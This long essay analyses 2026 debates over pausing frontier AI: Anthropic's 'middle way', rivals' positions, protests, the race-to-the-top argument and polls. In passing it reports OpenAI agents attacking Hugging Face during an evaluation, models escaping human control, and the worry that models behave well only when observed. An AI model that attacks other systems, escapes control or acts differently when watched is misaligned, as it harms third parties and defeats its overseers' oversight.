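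The promise is compatible with the argument that others would build AI anyway, although if stopping alone is pointless now, it might seem just as pointless after bad news. A careful company lowers the total risk only if care can make AI safer, so if safety proved impossible, Anthropic would have no reason to keep developing AI. The argument that others would build it anyway therefore can't justify Anthropic's course without the belief that safe AI is possible.

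For outsiders to be able to check a promise, the developer would have to state in advance which observations would count, who would decide whether they had occurred, and what work would end. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training larger models if METR reported that it could no longer tell whether models behaved well only because they were being observed. Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which it has dropped, was closer to this than its present promise is. In 2023 the company also said that in the worst case it would sound the alarm so that the world could respond. The 2026 sentence mentions only stopping, which would do much less good if other developers carried on.

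### Alexander's question

Zvi Mowshowitz relays Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei thinks a full pause would be bad even then, Mowshowitz wants him to say so and rely only on his other two objections. Mowshowitz presumes that this is Amodei's real view. The summary of a section on pausing in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* gives the same advice more generally, which is to ask first whether one would ideally want to pause, and then how to do it.

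A developer that would halt if its rivals did shares the halt advocates' goal, and the two can argue about treaties and inspections. A developer that would continue anyway has to defend building a dangerous technology without competitive pressure, based on its benefits and the belief that it can be made safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, gave a plain answer to a similar question in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He imagined an American moratorium on training runs above the scale of the best models of the day, with broad public support, lasting until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. He considered this "probably a good thing", a judgment that didn't require him to think it likely.

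Amodei's November essay doesn't say as plainly whether he would support a halt if everyone stopped. The word "undesirable" suggests he wouldn't, but the first reason he gives for it would no longer apply in that case. He had sounded more willing in January, on a panel in Davos with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, where he said that he would prefer slower progress, that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals would be very hard to get, and that without Chinese competition he and Hassabis could work something out. Those remarks were about slowing down and don't settle what he thinks of stopping.

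Hassabis has come closer to agreeing to a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, from March 2026, reports that he had informally agreed in principle to something like a mutual pause, in which each company stops its AI research if every other company in the world does. Anthropic had expressed interest but did not commit to one in its newly revised Responsible Scaling Policy. An explicit promise would put a developer at almost no disadvantage while its rivals refuse, so competition doesn't easily explain Anthropic's reluctance. Anthropic may dislike the idea of a full stop, or worry about having to judge whether every other company had really stopped.

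### Protests and public argument

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the others agreed to stop too. Google DeepMind told reporters that people would hold different views of AI and that safety had always been a priority. None of the three got what he asked for at the time.

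Hallin's categories are not enough to interpret this. A bland statement neither condemns the protesters nor answers them. Companies also have a decent reason not to negotiate with hunger strikers, since a concession might encourage others to do the same. Hassabis later accepted something close to Trazzi's demand in principle, although nobody can tell whether the protest influenced him.

The protests of 2026 were mostly marches and rallies. On 21 March, Stop the AI Race gathered outside AI companies' offices to ask them to commit to a mutual pause. It left Google DeepMind off its route because of what Hassabis had said. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Protesters returned to Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and PauseAI's British branch called a march in London for 21 November. A company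 can ignore crowds of this size without thinking their view illegitimate.

Violence threatens the standing of halt advocates more than the companies' silence does. On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The young man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence and intimidation. An opponent could still use the connection to push the whole movement into what Hallin called the sphere of deviance, the views that journalists treat as outside legitimate debate. That would be unfair, because PauseAI is proposing a treaty.

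When people accused Anthropic in November 2026 of planning to hand power over to AI systems, Amodei replied at length on Twitter, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, but that accusation is different from the case for a halt. The most detailed argument about unilateral pauses that autumn was among Alexander, Irving and Mowshowitz, none of whom runs an AI company. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, titled her criticism of Amodei's June essay "The pause-shaped hole in 'Policy on the AI Exponential'". Leaving a view out is one of the ways journalists in Hallin's account treated deviant opinions, but an essay about regulation also has to leave out a great deal for ordinary reasons.

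The case for a halt has become a legitimate controversy outside the companies, so any attempt by Anthropic to keep it out of serious discussion has failed. National news programmes interviewed Jacob Coxon about the danger of extinction after he resigned from Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Sanders was drafting his ban at the time, which fits Hallin's finding about Vietnam that a view gains a hearing once politicians take it up.

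### What employees may say

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' July letter, which they probably wouldn't have done if they wanted to suppress talk of slowing down. But he also explains that the drafters won so much support by asking only for preparation, avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown", and not spelling out the full danger. He thinks the letter said about as much as it could without losing signatures.

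The careful wording has two plausible causes. Some employees may want a halt but think it unwise to say so at work, while others may not want one. Readers can't tell from the letter which cause is at work, because a person with either view could sign it.

Formal restrictions on criticism by former staff have loosened since 2024. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their equity, but dropped the practice in May 2024 after an outcry. Anthropic had put similar clauses into some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that summer that the company was removing them because they conflicted with its mission.

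Many of the best-known warnings have still come from people leaving AI companies. Noahpinion lists Hinton at Google, Kokotajlo and two colleagues at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic. The list may exaggerate the pattern, since a resignation makes a better news story than a post by someone who stays. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks quitting a major company while raising the alarm obviously works. Alexander worries that if the most concerned people leave, nobody will be left to do the safety research when a company finally has to use up its lead over competitors.

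Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote that AI could kill everyone, so its staff can evidently be blunt about the danger. An OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer went further when they endorsed, under their own names, the Sanders and Casar ban, which would force their own employers to stop.

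## How other developers claim the middle

Leaders at Microsoft and OpenAI, like those at Anthropic, recommend a course between two mistakes. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, did so ten months before Amodei wrote of a "middle way", and Sam Altman of OpenAI described a "narrow middle path" within days of Amodei's essay. But the three disagree about what the mistakes are, and only Amodei counts not building AI as one.

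### Microsoft's limits on the kind of AI

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, rejected "binaries of boom and doom" and the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all tasks). He wanted Microsoft to put avoiding harm before accelerating. He criticized haste more harshly than fear, calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

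Suleyman's middle position is mostly about what to build, whereas Amodei's is about how carefully and how fast to build it. Suleyman wants systems that specialise in particular fields and have little autonomy, because he expects them to be easier to control. His example is a Microsoft system that, by the company's own figures, diagnosed 85% of a medical journal's difficult cases, against about 20% for the best doctors. But he also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported. Such a companion seems hard to restrict to one field, so his limit on generality may rule out little.

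Suleyman is blunter than Amodei about the uncertainty. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. Until someone does, he wants to understand the paths "both towards and away from superintelligence". A halt advocate could agree with all of this, but Suleyman ends by promising that his team will build superintelligence in its humanist form.

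### OpenAI's two dangers

OpenAI's leaders described their company differently as 2026 went on. In June, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan that was mainly about sharing AI's benefits with billions of people, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*. In September, Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he thought avoiding both dangers would require "walking a narrow middle path".

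Altman's middle path runs between two dangers, losing control and concentrated power, and neither is too much caution. Amodei's two mistakes, recklessness and not building, lie on one scale, so a company that slows down moves away from the first and toward the second. With Altman's dangers, slowing down might reduce the risk of losing control but do nothing about concentrated power, or even make it worse if a few companies set the pace among themselves. A halt that bound everyone could avoid both dangers, so his middle path is not an argument against such a halt. He rules it out separately: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'."

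Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes Altman giving "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example of the second danger. He didn't name the lab. The warning suits a company that has fallen behind, as Dave Karpf says OpenAI had, but it would apply equally to OpenAI if it regained the lead.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also ask for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They want the limits even for a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), because it too could slip beyond human control. On this point they are stricter than Amodei, whose proposed law would let a developer with good enough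 safeguards keep moving to the next level of capability.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss those gains. OpenAI says it would also use other evaluations, and detecting those gains would depend heavily on them.

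### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Indian Express reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded to Amodei's essay by pointing to his own proposal for an industry standards body. The body would write methods for assessing frontier models and work with American agencies and national laboratories to test them for national security risks. Hassabis didn't name any extremes in his response. His proposal is milder than the law Amodei asked for in November, but he had also informally agreed in principle to a mutual pause, which Anthropic hadn't committed to, so he may be closer to halt advocates than Amodei is.

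Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is more concerned with who holds power over AI than with how fast it advances. In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued that a handful of companies, institutions or governments shouldn't keep the power and benefits of advanced AI to themselves (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He sees little need for a middle way between caution and haste. He thinks the market already rewards caution, because customers won't want agents that don't do what they ask and companies face liability for harm. He predicted that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*).

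Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice. It works less well for an AI that serves its user but harms somebody else, or one that misbehaves before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, didn't claim a middle position in September either. He has been at both ends of the debate. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, then launched xAI within a few months to compete at the frontier.

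### Endorsing a slowdown and accepting a duty

The heads of these companies responded to Amodei's September essay within days.

| Who | Response to the essay | New commitment for his own company |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None |
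| Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supports outside evaluators, and wants AI's benefits spread widely | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company can slow down by itself when safety requires it | None, but he cited steps Meta had already taken |

Companies can easily agree that the industry should slow down when nobody has specified what they must do. Of the five, only Altman took on the duty that Amodei had just accepted for Anthropic, though OpenAI later gave its evaluators less access than he had promised.

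He also said that companies needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before they begin. This is right about evaluators and about the "safety cases" that OpenAI now writes before starting a major round of reinforcement learning, which argue that the training will be safe. It is less convincing for an agreement among competitors to limit their pace, because competition law exists to prevent that kind of deal. Amodei had asked for government help with such an agreement.

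Nadella welcomed efforts to make pacing "more than just talk". He also wanted open-source models to thrive alongside closed ones, and businesses to be able to use AI without depending on a single provider. Microsoft sells cloud computing and access to many companies' models, so both outcomes would be good for its business. That doesn't make his advice bad, but the suspicion that critics direct at Amodei applies to Nadella too.

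Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and Musk endorsed one, but Zuckerberg listed more actions. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, already used independent evaluators in several areas, and had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". These are Meta's own claims, and "serving people" could cover nearly anything. But if someone checked them, an outsider could learn more about Meta from these claims than about xAI from Musk's statement that "Dario is right".

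Smaller companies worried instead that a few frontier companies would settle safety behind closed doors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also objected, but his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Letting in evaluators from a company with different interests would answer part of Gomez's complaint, though Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face.

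Nine days after Altman endorsed the agreement on pacing, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, with people remaining part of the process. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI development. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop its successors, so both companies were calling for a slower pace while continuing the work that made them want one.

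### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic expects its example to change other companies through what it calls a "race to the top." Amodei describes this as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. His main example is recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice and say so to the companies they turned down. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He adds that rivals can adopt Anthropic's published safety research, and that its published analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

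He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it. If so, a rival should copy a practice when

r + c + p > k

where *r*, *c* and *p* are what it expects to gain from recruits, customers and the press, and *k* is what the practice costs. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible practices quickly. It should do much less for expensive ones, such as slower training, and it may spread only the outward form of a practice whose quality outsiders can't judge.

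Mowshowitz thinks the dynamic usually has good effects, but that it could mislead rivals. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may therefore praise a practice they don't much care about. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits want it. A more basic problem is that only Amodei has described these conversations, and he doesn't say how many there were, so outsiders have to look at what rivals did.

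### Which practices rivals copied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the best evidence for the race to the top, because other developers followed with frameworks of their own.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | 17 |

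No law required any of these frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved first, and they compete with Anthropic for many of the same researchers, which fits Amodei's account. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before a third, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. The deadline explains their timing much better than competition for recruits does, although Anthropic had helped show governments what to ask for.

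The copies also had the same weaknesses as the original. Altman said in September 2026 that these older frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models and not enough on their development. By then Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, so the race had done more to spread the frameworks than the promise that made them valuable.

The commitment to embedded evaluators spread much faster. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman promised to match Anthropic, using the same phrase, "employee-like access". Pressure from recruits can't explain this, since nobody had had time to turn down a job at OpenAI over evaluators. Fear of bad press might, since refusing would have looked terrible two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

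OpenAI was already moving in this direction before Amodei's essay. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, published the day before the essay, that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. The report linked this to recent incidents in which models had escaped human control. The incidents probably explain why OpenAI was willing to slow down, and the essay explains why it chose this particular promise. That gives Anthropic some influence, but less than if OpenAI had been content with its old pace.

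OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of 30 November are poor evidence either way. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that OpenAI's call for limits came hours after Amodei's second essay. A new policy on superintelligence takes longer than that to develop, so OpenAI had presumably prepared it earlier and perhaps chosen the date because of Anthropic. OpenAI asked for ceilings on capability, which Anthropic hadn't proposed, and didn't copy Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

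OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic too. In September Altman wrote that OpenAI was preparing safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs, and hoped other companies would build on the idea. In November Amodei proposed that the law require a risk assessment when a developer begins training a model. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, two months before Anthropic announced it was putting off pretraining. Anthropic may have reached both decisions independently, but the sequence doesn't look like one company leading and the others following.

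A leader can also lower standards. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic may have had good reasons. But if rivals copy its good practices to avoid looking worse, they can also drop a practice once Anthropic skips it.

These cases suggest that Anthropic's example affects which measures other companies choose. Government deadlines and serious incidents better explain when companies act. Amodei seems to accept that setting an example has limits, since UA.News quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law."

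### The race in capabilities

Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits "a real tension" between gaining influence by leading and speeding up the whole field. Mowshowitz, more harshly, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that rivals join it in both races.

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in *T* years without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's presence brings it forward by *a* years. Suppose also that its example raises the amount of useful safety work the industry does each year by a fraction *g*. More safety work gets done in total only if

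(1 + g)(T − a) > T, or g > a / (T − a)

If *T* is five years and Anthropic brings the danger forward by one, its example has to increase useful safety work by more than 25%. If it brings the danger forward by two and a half years, the work has to more than double. Nobody knows these quantities, and Amodei doesn't estimate them when he says Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

Mowshowitz also objects that even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. Suppose Anthropic's example raises safety work by 50%, so that the industry completes six years' worth at the old rate instead of five. If making superintelligence safe takes twenty years' worth, both totals are far too small, and getting superintelligence earlier is just a loss. So whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how hard the safety problem is, and a list of practices that rivals copied doesn't measure that.

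### When most rivals claim the middle

Anthropic's version is unusual because Amodei makes the company's own commercial success part of the case for safety. Suleyman proposes a safer kind of AI, Altman wants to spread power out and limit superintelligence, and Zuckerberg says each company can look after its own models. None of these arguments requires the speaker's company to be ahead, but Amodei's works best when Anthropic is. Being ahead also benefits Anthropic's shareholders, which makes it harder to tell when the company is leading for the sake of safety.

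Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Zuckerberg's refusal fits this explanation, because a company that is behind needs a chance to catch up. But Altman and Musk were also behind, and both endorsed the idea. Fear of an accident, or of the public's reaction to one, explains their support better than their competitive position does.

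As more rivals claim to be careful, Anthropic's reason for existing gets weaker. One careful company lowers total risk most when the others are careless. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft really were as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic's strategy would have succeeded, and its presence at the frontier would add much less safety while still adding to the competition. If they only sound careful, claiming to be careful no longer helps the public tell the companies apart, and Anthropic needs outside checks to show that it is different.

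Agreement among rivals also weakens the excuse that everyone else insists on racing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has the same problem. Companies that would prefer to go slower if they could trust their rivals to do so need a way to check on one another more than they need persuading.

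OpenAI and Anthropic now also make similar final promises. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. Like Anthropic with its promise to stop, OpenAI names nobody outside the company who would decide when to act on that promise.

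## Whether the position lies in the middle

A position can be in the middle in three senses. It can lie halfway between two positions somebody calls extreme. It can be the median view in some population, with no more than half the people wanting something stricter and no more than half wanting something looser. Or it can be the view the evidence supports best, if that view falls between its rivals. Amodei's "middle way" runs between two mistakes, which is the first sense. He also thinks it is right, and a reader can easily come away believing that most sensible people agree with him.

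### Two groups with the same extremes

A position can be in the middle in one sense and far from it in another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and each person chooses one of the seven positions, from no special rules to a lasting ban. The numbers are invented.

| Position | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No special rules | 30 | 5 |
| 2. Disclosure | 25 | 6 |
| 3. Mandatory testing | 15 | 9 |
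| 4. Power to block a release | 10 | 12 |
| 5. Limits on pace | 8 | 15 |
| 6. Temporary or conditional pause | 7 | 35 |
| 7. Lasting ban | 5 | 18 |

Both groups have the same two extremes, so they have the same halfway point, position 4, which is a power to block releases. The median of each group, ordered from least to most restrictive, lies between the 50th and 51st people, who both want disclosure in group A and a temporary pause in group B. A politician who proposed a power to block releases would be two places stricter than group A's median and two places looser than group B's, and could truthfully tell both groups that the proposal was halfway between the extremes.

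The halfway point also moves when a speaker leaves options out. If limits on pace are the strictest restriction mentioned, the halfway point becomes mandatory testing, which is three places looser than group B's median.

None of this depends on how dangerous AI is. Group A might want so little because its members have never heard of the attack on Hugging Face, and group B might want so much because its members just watched a film about killer robots, but the evidence could support position 5 in either case.

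### Polls on the pace of AI

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei's call for pacing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too or the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China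 highly important, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control.

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, he was moving towards a view that most Americans seem to have held for three years. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In May 2026, 71% of Americans in a YouGov and Economist poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differ too much to show a trend.

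Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noticed the gap at the time. He wrote about the 2023 survey in his newsletter and saw "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people, he thought, much more cautious about AI.

Some poll questions make a slow pace hard to reject because it sounds prudent and the alternative sounds careless. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 Axios and Harris poll in which 77% said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes.

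### How wording changes support for a halt

Depending on the question, between a fifth and four-fifths of American voters seem to want some kind of halt. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a September 2026 survey in which the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan from Sanders and Casar. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The table gives shortened versions of the questions.

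| Poll | Question | For stopping | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Would you choose a ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
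| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Would you choose a ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Do you favour a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist? | 67% | 16% |

The second and fourth rows come from the same people, surveyed on the same two days. Both questions are about holding back more powerful AI, yet one gets 82% support and the other 21%. Part of the difference is that AI smarter than humans sounds more alarming than AI more powerful than today's. The format also matters, because respondents tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative, whereas in the other question they had to choose between the ban and mandatory standards.

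The institute's questions on data centres are a cleaner test, because only the alternative to the ban changed between them. A local ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules.

The Data for Progress question didn't offer an alternative either, and it combined two measures, so someone who wanted only the pause may have said yes to both. Still, 63% of Republicans supported a plan written by two progressives, which is more than one would expect from party loyalty.

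The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people will support more than one approach at once. In its survey, 73% of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Only 5% wanted developers to go as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and could have chosen questions that suit its cause, but Verasight found very similar support for a temporary pause.

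Voters can also oppose a technology without agreeing on what lawmakers should do about it. At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% may want a ban, while others may just want somebody other than a company to build it.

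### Where the median voter stands

The AI Policy Institute's three pairings give a rough idea of where the median voter stands. The options can be ordered by strictness (no regulation, mandatory standards, a ban), and I assume that each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. The 21% of voters who pick a ban over standards must then like the ban best, and the 8% who pick no regulation over standards must like no regulation best. Neither share is close to half, so the median voter wants standards.

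The third pairing shows which way the other voters lean. When the institute removed standards as an option, support for the ban rose 42 points, from 21% to 63%, while support for no regulation rose nine points, from 8% to 17%. So people who liked standards best preferred a ban to no rules by more than four to one. The calculation treats undecided voters crudely, and the institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, but the gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

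Amodei's June and November 2026 proposals to make safety testing compulsory are therefore close to what the median American voter seems to want. In 2025 he preferred laws that required only disclosure, which was probably less regulation than the median voter wanted, since nearly three-quarters of adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll already wanted heavy regulation. Public opinion on pacing is harder to judge. The CBS poll suggests that slowing down is popular, but none of these polls made people choose between slower progress and mandatory standards.

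Of the two views that Amodei rejects, a halt is much more popular than no regulation, which is the least popular option. Mandatory standards are much more popular than a halt. If extreme views are those that few people hold, the accelerationists fit that description much better than the halt advocates do.

Results for smaller groups within these polls are less reliable. The AI Policy Institute found that worry about AI rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. The questions and samples differed, but a claim about what young people think of AI should probably not depend on either poll alone.

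### What researchers want

Researchers who study AI seem less keen on slowing down than the public. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran an online survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to nearly 50%. Unless many of the others wanted a complete stop, the median researcher in the survey favoured less restriction than Amodei.

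About 30% of the same researchers found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. Many apparently believe in a serious risk without wanting a slowdown, perhaps because they expect people to misuse AI at any speed or doubt that a slowdown would work.

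A much larger survey from late 2023 found a similar split. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% chose the current pace and 38% chose a faster one. The median answer was therefore the current pace, and no poll of the public has produced a similar result.

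Neither survey measures what people inside frontier companies think. The employees' July letter had more than a thousand signatures, but nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined to sign.

### What officials want

In Washington, the strongest resistance to slowing down comes from the president. Trump cited the race with China and, in a call to a conference on 14 September, dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

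Even Trump doesn't quite oppose all rules. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) notes that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett went further, calling Amodei's proposals "actually pretty sensible moves" that other companies could follow, as The Business Times' *Whoever wins AI wins* reports. Hassett praised the outline of pacing the day before Trump called the fears behind it a hoax.

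Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, also claimed the middle. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "we've got to have balance" while he rejected a moratorium and warned Congress against rushing to regulate. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. His position is at the lax end of the seven, close to what Amodei criticises as self-regulation, so a voter can learn very little about the policy from the word "balance".

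A halt has some support in Congress, but it is far from becoming law. Landes notes that the Sanders and Casar bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections. The day after the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She sits on a House subcommittee that deals with cybersecurity and information technology but holds no leadership post on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

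Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres that November, out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Landes and Tom's Hardware both attribute them mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so it would be a mistake to count them as votes for a halt.

### What accelerationists say about Anthropic

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, has attacked Anthropic for longer and in more detail than most accelerationists. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that the company kept making headlines with "the most sensationalist version" of legitimate concerns. In October he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

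Amodei answered a week later, on 21 October 2025, with a public statement. He listed points on which Anthropic agreed with the administration, including much of its AI Action Plan, and said the company had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

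The exemption is a good answer about SB 53, because start-ups that don't have to follow the law have no compliance costs. It is a weaker answer to Sacks's later complaint about requiring approval before release. By August 2026 he was calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicting that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, collects these remarks. Long queues would do real harm, and would hurt a company with one model more than a company with ten. But it's odd to expect the rule to protect the leading developers, who release frontier models most often and would spend the most time in the queue.

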